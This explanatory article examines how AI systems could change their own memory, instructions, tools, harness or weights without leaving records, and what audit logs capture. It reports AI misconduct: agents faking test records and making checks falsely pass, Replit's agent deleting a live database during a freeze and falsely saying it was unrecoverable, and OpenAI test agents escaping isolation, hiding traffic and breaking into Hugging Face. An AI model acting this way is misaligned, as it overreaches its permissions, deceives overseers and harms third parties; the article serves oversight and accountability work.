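# Unlogged self-modification in AI systems and the role of audit logs

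## The parts of an AI system that can change, and what an audit log is

Unlogged self-modification is a lasting change to an AI system that is caused by the system's own output and missing from the operator's records. The change may be to the model's weights, its standing instructions, its stored notes, its tools or the code around it. An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone other than the actor can later establish what happened. Audit logs matter here because auditors, regulators and courts mostly know a deployed system through its records. If a system could change itself without leaving a record, a test it passed in March would be weak evidence about the system customers use in June.

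A chatbot that only returned text was unlikely to modify itself. Self-modification is more likely with agents. An agent is a model that takes a sequence of actions toward a goal inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. Some of those actions can reach the agent's own files. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that leading coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code and configuration.

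### One assistant and its parts

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented but ordinary case. A retail bank deploys an assistant that answers customers' questions about mortgages, while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. The bank takes a model from an outside provider and trains it further on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's own mortgage policies. Its engineers write prompt templates, choose settings that control the length and variety of the answers, and connect the model to the product catalogue so it can look up current rates. Suppose the bank also gives the assistant a memory, as many commercial products now do, where it saves notes about a customer for the next visit.

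The model is only one part of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The mortgage assistant has six parts that can change.

| Part | What it is in the mortgage assistant | Who can normally write to it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
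| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output | The provider, and the bank's machine-learning team when it trains the model further | When the serving software loads the new file |
| Serving software and settings | The programs that run the model, the choice of model version, the length and variety of answers | Operations engineers at the bank or the provider | At the next restart or settings update |
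| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every conversation | The engineers who maintain the templates | At the next model call or the next session |
| Memory | Saved notes about customers | The assistant itself, through the harness, and staff with access | When the harness next loads the note |
| Tools | The catalogue lookup, the hand-over to a loan officer | The bank's engineers, or the supplier of an outside tool | The next time the tool runs |
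| Harness code | The program that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and checks permissions | The bank's developers, through its release process | At the next release or restart |

The table omits the product catalogue because it is part of the environment in which the agent works, which Gertler and colleagues exclude from their definition of the harness. By that definition, a rise in mortgage rates doesn't count as a change to the assistant, even though it changes the assistant's answers.

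Memory is the part that the assistant ordinarily writes itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents how this works in its coding agent, Claude Code. People write instruction files, which the software loads at the start of each session. Claude also saves notes about the user's corrections and preferences as plain text files on the user's machine, and this feature is on by default in local sessions. Every new conversation loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, whichever is less. The notes remain until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. The software deletes session transcripts after a set period, so a note can outlast the transcript of the session in which Claude wrote it.

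*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that assembles the system prompt at start-up from several components, including persistent memory. Whoever writes the memory may therefore also be writing part of the instructions, so the rows of the table separate files and permissions more cleanly than they separate effects. The harness in *Harness^2* (2026) keeps all eight of its editable components as files, from the system prompt to the code that runs between tool calls. Changing any of them is an ordinary file edit, and whether an agent can make it depends on whether the agent has write access to the folder.

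Tools are different because an outside supplier can change one without the bank doing anything. Gertler and colleagues mention an attack in which a tool changes after it has been vetted but is still trusted. An auditor would need a record of such a change to know what was running, even though it is not self-modification, since the assistant's output did not cause it.

Some parts of a system also control its behavior more strictly than others. In Claude Code, instruction files and memory are context that the model tries to follow but may not. The software enforces the permission rules in its settings regardless of what the model outputs. A false note in the mortgage assistant's memory might change an answer about fixed rates, whereas an edit to its permission rules could let it do things the bank had prohibited.

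### Training, inference and the current conversation

Training sets the weights. The model receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss, L, scores how far that output falls from the desired one. The training program works out how the loss would shift with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, η is the step size, and ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Fine-tuning, which the bank did with its transcripts, further updates the finished model using a smaller, more specific set of examples.

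Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The serving software loads the weights, θ, and splits the customer's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses θ and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. These calculations use the weights but don't change them, because inference involves no loss, slopes or update step. The software temporarily stores intermediate results to save work, but discarding them doesn't affect the weights. After ten thousand questions about mortgages, the weights file is bit-for-bit identical to what it was before the first. Some research systems, including *SIA* (2026), deliberately add weight updates to an agent's work cycle, but the usual deployed agent is a frozen model with editable material around it, as *Harness Updating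 Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) describes.

A chatbot can use what the customer typed five minutes ago because the harness sends the earlier text again with each new message. *Phronix* (2026) describes the model itself as stateless, keeping nothing beyond what the caller puts back into the prompt. If a customer mentions an income of £40,000 and then closes the window, the next conversation starts without that figure. The bank may still have a transcript, but it has no influence on the model unless someone feeds it back in.

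The text of the current conversation is a temporary change, though it can alter the assistant's behaviour a great deal while it lasts. A lasting change still has an effect in a new session. The same sentence can be either, depending on where the harness puts it. "This customer prefers fixed rates" is temporary if it appears only in the conversation, and lasting once the harness saves it to memory. The difference can matter even within one long session. When Claude Code condenses the conversation to make room, it rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation may disappear.

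Self-modification includes only lasting changes caused by the system's own output. If an engineer rewrites the system prompt, that is not self-modification. The model emits only text, so it cannot even save a note by itself. A tool or other harness code has to turn that text into a write to a file, and the harness can record the write at that point.

### Audit logs and other records

In the bank's case, a customer follows the assistant's guidance and later learns from the underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to find out which model version, prompt template and settings were in use when the assistant gave its guidance, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had approved all of this. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

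An audit log is meant to record changes to an AI system's parts in one sequence. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. It defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including who gained access and what operations took place, and one version of the definition refers to documentary evidence. Its definition of an *audit trail* requires enough detail for someone to reconstruct the events that led to a given result. The two terms are close enough in use to treat as one, and this requirement is the demanding part of the definition. Ojewale and colleagues would also include approvals, and any waivers of the usual rules, in the same record as the technical events. They caution that even a complete record of this kind establishes the order of events but not their causes.

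A trace is a narrower record that covers a single agent run step by step: inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. The trace of the disputed conversation would show the customer's question, the catalogue lookup, the rates it returned and the answer. It might well not show that an engineer had replaced the prompt template the evening before, since that happened outside the run. The harness usually produces the trace, too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging and tracing every step among the harness's functions, so a change to the harness can also change how runs are recorded.

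Operators collect ordinary monitoring data, such as response times, error counts and complaint rates, to keep a service running. This data can suggest that something has changed without identifying what. In spring 2026, for example, Claude Code users complained of worse results for weeks. Willison (2026) noted that the causes lay in the harness, not the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. A change on 26 March contained a bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. On 16 April the company added a system-prompt instruction to make answers shorter, which hurt code quality, and withdrew the instruction four days later. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect of the overlapping changes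 looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, that the reports were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. People made all of these changes, and nothing suggests that any went unrecorded. But if a developer can have trouble seeing the effect of its own edits, behaviour alone is a poor way to find out that a system has changed.

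Change control is the procedure by which people propose, test, approve and record a change and, if necessary, reverse it. NIST's nearest term is configuration control, which its *configuration control* entry describes as protection against improper modifications before, during and after a system goes into use. VITA's *Change Control*, a glossary entry from Virginia's state IT agency, gives the aim as control and traceability for all changes. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a reprint of the relevant item in NIST's catalogue of security controls, lists keeping records of changes for a set period among the duties. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, which presents the same item, expressly includes unscheduled and unauthorized changes. For the mortgage assistant, a new prompt template would routinely pass through change control. A note that the assistant saves to its own memory probably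 would not, unless the bank had decided to treat memory as configuration.

### Altered records and missing ones

According to the reference-work entry *Tamper Evidence*, engineers regard the vendors' term "tamper-proof" as an aspiration and speak instead of tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. The entry concerns physical devices, where tamper evidence means that interference leaves an irreversible mark for a later inspection to find. A wax seal is an old example, since anyone can break it but nobody can easily restore it. A tamper-evident log works on the same principle, usually by linking each entry to the previous one with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. An intruder with enough access may still alter or delete entries, and the log makes this detectable only if someone checks it afterwards.

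Tamper evidence protects only what has entered the log. Suppose that the assistant's memory gains an instruction to recommend one particular mortgage. If the harness logged the write and someone later deleted the entry, the broken sequence would reveal the deletion. If the harness never logged the write, the sequence is unbroken and every check on it succeeds. The entry may also have been false from the start, naming an action other than the one that took place, in which case the log preserves the error. Gertler and colleagues recommend storage that the agent cannot write to, but add that it cannot by itself establish that every event was captured or that a recorded action matches the one executed. An intact log therefore doesn't rule out an unlogged change, even though a supplier may offer it as proof that nothing happened.

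### Three questions in one

Whether an AI system could modify itself off the record breaks down into three separate questions:

1. Can the system cause a lasting change to one of its parts?
2. Can that change escape the record, either because no entry arises or because the entry is false or later altered?
3. Would anyone notice?

Whether an AI system can make a lasting change, whether that change escapes the log, and whether anyone notices are separate questions. The mortgage assistant makes a lasting change each time it saves a note, because the bank built it to do so. Whether the note is logged depends on where logging takes place. If the harness logs only writes that pass through its memory function, a note that reaches the same file by another path may leave no entry. Unless a person or a separate program compares the stored notes with the log, even a properly recorded change can go unnoticed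 for months. With the weights, most of the difficulty is in making a change at all. Inference does not write to them, so the assistant would need access to a training job or to the weights file itself.

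## How an AI system could change itself

Analyzing how an AI system could change any part of itself means identifying what the model outputs, which other component turns that output into a lasting change, what permission that component needs and what record it leaves. These changes range from saving a note, which the bank's mortgage assistant does during ordinary work, to altering the code and data a company uses to train the assistant's replacement. More fundamental changes mostly require more access.

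### Memory and notes

When a customer mentions to a bank's AI assistant that she wants a fixed rate, the assistant can ask its memory tool to save a sentence about it. The harness checks that the tool is switched on and writes the sentence to a file or database. The bank gave the harness write access to that store when it enabled the feature, so nobody approves the individual note.

A plain text file holds only the current wording and the time of the last edit. If the assistant later replaces "prefers fixed rates" with "prefers tracker rates", an ordinary file system doesn't keep the old sentence, though a backup might. The trace of the conversation would show the request to the memory tool, but the note may be kept longer than the trace. A year later, the bank could easily have a note that affects every conversation with a customer and no record of how the note came about.

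### Instruction files

People usually write instruction files themselves and expect them to stay unchanged. To change one, the model outputs an edit, and a file-editing tool or a command line carries it out. The tool needs write access to the folder that holds the file. A coding agent often has this access, because many projects keep the instruction file beside the code the agent is meant to edit. The mortgage assistant wouldn't have it unless the bank's engineers gave it a general file tool.

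Software teams usually keep such files under version control, a system that stores successive versions of a project, each with a name, a time and the changes from the previous version. This is a much better record than notes get, but it has gaps. The system stores a version only when a person or the agent commits a change. It also takes the name from the account used, so a change that an agent makes under an engineer's account may look like the engineer's own work.

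Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, considers what follows when an agent can rewrite its own instructions. The motivating case is Aineko, a live agent with character files that it can edit itself. Such an edit changes the agent's behaviour as soon as the harness next loads the file. Tallam divides a persistent agent into five layers:

1. pretraining
2. post-training alignment, the later training that sets a model's default behaviour and what it refuses
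3. self-narrative, meaning character files and role prompts
4. memory
5. changes to the weights during use

Tallam puts memory deeper than instruction files, although both are readable text. Anyone can compare an instruction file with its earlier version and restore that version. A reviewer can read a saved note but can't tell from it how strongly it will shape later decisions.

A formula then scores how hard each layer is to govern:

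g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change and o is how easily someone can observe one. All four run from 0 to 1. The small constant ε, which Tallam sets at 0.05, keeps the result finite when a layer is almost invisible. For memory, Tallam's values give

g = 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) / (0.55 + 0.05) ≈ 0.61

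The same calculation gives 0.90 for weights and only 0.02 for self-narrative, which changes most often but is easy to see and undo. Tallam chose the inputs to illustrate the framework and did not measure them in any system, so the scores are not evidence that memory is thirty times harder to govern than an instruction file. The formula does show how logging would lower the score. If the bank logged every note together with the text it replaced, and this raised both observability and reversibility to 0.90 (also an invented figure), the score for memory would fall to about 0.06.

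Tallam also tested what happens when someone restores an agent's instruction file but leaves its memory unchanged. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored its answers. The agent's original self-description stressed careful reasoning and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that stressed brief, decisive answers, then put the agent through repeated interactions in which users rewarded speed and confidence. The agent could save these interactions to memory. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memory. In each condition, the agent answered five ambiguous, high-stakes questions on topics such as a suspicious payment or a security patch.

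The score for the decisive trait was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 after the edit and the accumulated memory, and 5.4 after the revert. The share of the shift that survived is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Restoring the instruction file undid only about a third of the change. A reviewer who checked only that file would have found nothing wrong with it.

This is a small study by a single author, with one family of models, five tasks and a language model as judge. The result is also partly explained by the notes, which concerned users who wanted speed and confidence, and which the agent could still read. In a second pilot, Tallam used one small model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and replaced the judge with direct measures of how far the answers moved from the baseline. By the measure based on meaning, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 unrelated technical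 questions and answers that neither model had written. Tallam concedes that the pilot can't separate a lingering effect of memory from the effect of any change in the model's input text.

Tallam also notes that because the model itself is stateless, restoring the instructions and clearing the memory would give it exactly the same input as at baseline. With frozen weights, then, an operator can reverse the changes completely if they know everything that changed. An operator with a good record of instruction files but a poor record of memory might make only the partial revert used in the experiment.

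### Tools and settings

An agent with a command line can write itself a tool. The model outputs a short program, the command line saves it, and the agent runs it in a later step. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-agent as the first software agent to keep changing itself while it works on a task, mostly by changing its tools.

To create a tool for itself, an agent needs permission to save and run files in its workspace, which most coding agents have. Operators often delete a coding agent's workspace when the task ends, and the tool is then only a temporary change. The change lasts if the operator keeps the workspace or the agent saves the tool into the project. The trace would normally contain the tool's code, as part of the command that created it. But an ordinary trace doesn't mark that command as a change to the agent, and the command may be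 one of hundreds that created ordinary project files.

Settings are usually lines in a configuration file or entries on an administration page. To change one, the model would output the new value, and a file tool or the page's programming interface would store it. This requires write access to the file or an administrator's credentials for the page. Administration pages commonly record who changed what, but a configuration file outside version control leaves as little record of a change as a saved note does.

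The settings that matter most are the rules that limit the AI system's own actions. If a bank kept these rules in a folder that its AI assistant could write to, the assistant could use its permission to edit files to give itself more permissions. Storing the rules where the assistant can't edit them prevents this more reliably than instructing it to leave them alone.

### Harness code

The harness is ordinary software, so a model that can write software can also modify its harness. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code writes about 90% of its own code. The agent writes a proposed change, and the company's build system turns accepted changes into a release. This process requires permission to merge code and to release it. It leaves a relatively full record, because version control stores the code changes and the release system stores the version numbers. The developers have that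 record, but a customer may have only the version number.

Research systems let the agent's changes take effect more directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues substituted tests. Their system starts with one agent, which has a command line and a file editor, and repeats the following loop:

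1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives that proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The fixed program tests the new agent, first on 10 coding tasks and then on more if it does well.
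5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. Two of the changes on the way to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score. One full run took about two weeks.

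Solving half of SWE-bench is no longer impressive, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) treats the benchmark as saturated. The experiment is still informative because the model's weights never changed, so the whole gain came from the code around it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A change that an agent makes to its own harness can therefore remain effective after the model that wrote it is replaced, and a record of model versions alone would not show that change.

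The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They also kept every archived agent, its parent and the code differences between them, which gave a complete lineage of changes. The agents could not edit the programs that selected parents and maintained the archive. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which ran the project with a university laboratory, reports that an agent produced a false record of tests that had never run. It also says the lineage exposed a separate case in which an agent made a check falsely report success. A model's own text about its work is weak evidence of what happened, and the lineage was stronger evidence because a separate program kept it.

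The tests were a weaker safeguard because they measured coding skill. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour, and that repeated changes could leave the code too complex for people to follow. They report finding no malicious behaviour in their agents.

Some other designs let the agent change more of the system. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable. Whether the agent can also alter the record then depends on what the builders let it access. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program while it runs. The patch changes the copy in the computer's working memory but leaves the source file unchanged, so version control has no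 change to store. The patch is lost after a restart unless something saves it.

### Weights

An agent that can edit any text file still can't usefully rewrite its weights by typing, because the file contains billions of numbers and none of them individually represents the bank's lending policy. Tallam cites model-editing research in which scientists changed particular associations inside a model, but they also needed a program to calculate the new numbers. A model can, however, write training data and settings for a training program.

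Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that works this way. In one experiment, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. This output is the self-edit, SE. A separate training program then fine-tunes the model on it:

θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce examples, and θ′ is the updated set of weights. The program then tests the updated model on questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. These steps form the inner loop. An outer loop compares the candidate self-edits for each passage and trains the model to write more self-edits like the one that most helped it answer the questions.

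Zweiger and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on passages from a standard reading test. Without the passage, the unmodified model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own statements raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with statements from the much larger GPT-4.1.

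In a second experiment, the model chose among ready-made ways to generate more training examples from a few puzzles, and set the length and speed of its own training. Its success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before the outer loop had trained it to make these choices and 0% with no weight update. These figures come from only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable with the right settings. With the best settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

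In SEAL, the researchers' training program made every change to the model's weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, makes this restriction explicit. A self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the software around the model, but in both studies the model could output only data and training settings, which a fixed procedure applied. SEAL therefore shows that a model can choose much of what it learns, but it doesn't show a model gaining control of the training program.

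To use this route in a deployed system, an agent would need permission to start a training job with access to the weights and suitable chips. The retrained model would also have to be put into service. The mortgage assistant does not have permission to start a training job or to deploy a model.

Training software usually leaves more of a record than a memory tool does. It commonly saves its settings, the loss over time and periodic copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The record may still omit versions that nobody kept. One round of SEAL's outer loop made 250 trial updates, five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and most were only for comparison. SEAL also used low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change the model's calculations while the original weights stay fixed. If an operator keeps an adapter in a separate file, a log that covers only the main weights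 file won't show the change.

A log entry that names the training material would not fully describe its effect either. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually did worse on passages it had learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If the bank's assistant learned a new policy on early repayment this way, its answers on another subject could change without any log entry mentioning that subject. SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each self-edit, and it needs questions with known answers for every passage. A bank could write such questions for its own policies, but ordinary customer conversations don't come with them.

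### Weight updates from live use

At least one commercial product does update its weights from live use. Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, includes a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains Tab on users' reactions, using reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely in future. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

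0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to stay silent when a suggestion has a lower chance of success. Jain said it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

By March 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor's systems collect billions of tokens of interaction, turn users' reactions into rewards, calculate new weights and run a set of tests. If the tests show no serious decline, the company deploys the new version, and it can do so several times a day. The measured gains were modest. Edits that stayed in users' code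 rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer can't start an update or decide what goes into one, but it has some influence over its future weights because it is trained on its own outputs and the reactions to them. At one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Composer is a borderline case of self-modification because its outputs help cause the changes to its weights, but the company's training system makes them.

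There is also no reason to think these updates go unrecorded, since each one passes through a training job, a test and a deployment, and all three ordinarily leave records with the company. But an outsider who tested Composer in the morning would need an identifier for the exact checkpoint, not just the product's name, to know whether a customer was using the same weights that evening. Cursor's pace seems unusual. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers released a new model only every few months.

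### The code and data that train a successor

A model can also affect its replacement. It may write part of the training software, design experiments whose results guide the next model, or generate training data. These outputs pass through the company's code repository and training cluster and shape the new model's weights. The successor is a different system, but a bank's customers may know both as the same mortgage assistant, updated by the provider.

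This route is ordinary practice in at least one leading laboratory. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A company spokesperson had given Fortune a range of 70% to 90% in January. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower.

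Anthropic was even more cautious in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, but Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. An AI system can write most of a company's code and have a much smaller effect on the pace of its research. The share of code may be more relevant to an audit log, because every merged line could change later systems.

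Claude's part in research is harder to measure. In one project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

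Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged that the company's best model proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64% of these cases, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was known to be poor, the figure is weak evidence of who has better judgement overall. All of these numbers come from the company's own data. Anthropic says that people still set the direction of research and that large gaps remain in Claude's choice of goals.

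To affect a successor, an agent needs to get code or data accepted and have enough computing power to train on them. Some agents already work close to the training systems. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude traced the fault to a single setting in about two hours. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. Anthropic expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it, and says human review will become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can read it. The repository would still show who approved each change, but an approval is weaker evidence when the reviewer had no time to understand the code.

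Training data can affect a successor model as much as code can. Zweiger and colleagues suggest a dedicated model that writes new pretraining data for other models. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work an agent that rewrites its own model's training script. Neither group demonstrated these extensions.

Version control records code well, but it records much less about how an agent arrived at the code, what else it tried, or where its data came from. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what 24 systems for automated research make public. Developers released the code for 83% of the systems, but released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An outside reviewer would therefore often be able to read the program but not establish what it did. The survey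 covered only public releases, so some developers may hold fuller records privately.

The table assumes ordinary software, with no logging added for the purpose.

| Route | What performs the write | Permission it needs | Record left by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and notes | The harness's memory tool | Write access to the memory store, which usually comes with the feature | Current text and time of last edit; the tool call, while the trace lasts |
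| Instruction files | A file-editing tool or command line | Write access to the folder | Old and new text if version control covers the file and someone commits the change; otherwise as for notes |
| Tools | A command line or file-editing tool | Permission to save and run programs in the workspace | The command in the trace; the file itself, if the workspace survives |
| Settings | A file-editing tool or an administration interface | Write access to the configuration file, or an administrator's credentials | Current value; often a history of changes made through the interface |
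| Harness code | A build and release system, or a program that installs the agent's edits | Rights to merge and release, or write access to the running code | Version history for committed code; little or nothing for a patch made only in the running program |
| Weights | A training program, followed by the serving software that loads the result | Access to the weights and training chips, and the right to deploy | Training settings, loss and saved checkpoints; possibly nothing for discarded trials |
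| Code and data for a successor | The developer's repository and training cluster | Rights to merge code or supply data, and computing power for training | Version history and training settings; the agent's own traces only if the developer keeps them |

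## Cases in which the record was missing, incomplete or false

In several incidents since 2025, the records available to investigators were incomplete, partly false or unread for weeks. In most of these incidents, an AI agent changed someone else's system or a record of its own actions. Fewer involved lasting changes to the agent itself, and none provides evidence that a deployed model changed its own weights.

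### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent twelve days building an application with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.

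The agent admitted the deletion to Lemkin, but it also told him, falsely, that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that Replit's rollback function worked after all. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual and adds that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

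Lemkin could not have told from the agent's text alone which of its statements to believe. He found out by using versions of the database that Replit's systems had stored, which what the agent said did not affect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's false record of tests was a similar case.

The stored versions could show that the data still existed, but not why the agent had deleted it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. NDTV reports that he also promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, so the company had apparently not yet established the cause when he wrote. The press accounts rely mostly on posts by the two men, and readers can't check those posts against a trace of the agent's run.

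### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much larger case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company did not intend to release. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a flaw in a program to exploit, but some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got round both restrictions through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they set up a shared message board there. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

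Investigators had four main records to work from.

| Record | Who held it | What it helped establish | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and network logs | Hugging Face | Which machines and data the agents reached | Which model was behind the actions |
| Agent logs on an outside computer | A third party's sandbox, until Hugging Face retrieved them | The sequence of about 17,600 actions | An unknown share that Hugging Face did not recover |
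| Agent transcripts | OpenAI | The actions and written reasoning in about 1,300 runs | Activity lost in resets, the ends of some runs, the time of each action |
| Copy of the main message board | OpenAI | The content of more than 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents sent by other routes |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to a "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. But according to the detailed timeline that the company published later that month, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the outside sandbox and matched them to its own. The figure of 17,600 is therefore a minimum.

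Hugging Face could not at first read all the logs it did have, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that decoding later revealed, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. The summary also says that Hugging Face used network logs to rule out bulk copying from one internal database. The company could do this only because it had recorded ordinary traffic before anyone knew there was an attack.

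OpenAI's August technical report explains how the two companies found the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, Hugging Face had a record of the actions but did not know who was behind them, and OpenAI had not connected its transcripts of the agents with the intrusion.

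### How much the transcripts captured

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack.

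METR also estimated how much of the activity its transcripts captured. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. From this, it concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most of the transcripts were missing small pieces, so METR estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the activity. Some pieces were lost when the agents' working environments reset, which wiped the most recent entries. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended early.

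The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Without times, an investigator can read what each agent did but may not be able to tell which of two agents acted first.

OpenAI's choice of records also affected the findings. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Searching for known signs tends to miss agents that contributed in other ways. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI provided a more inclusive set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first, and METR substantially revised its report. Nothing suggests that OpenAI selected the first set in bad faith.

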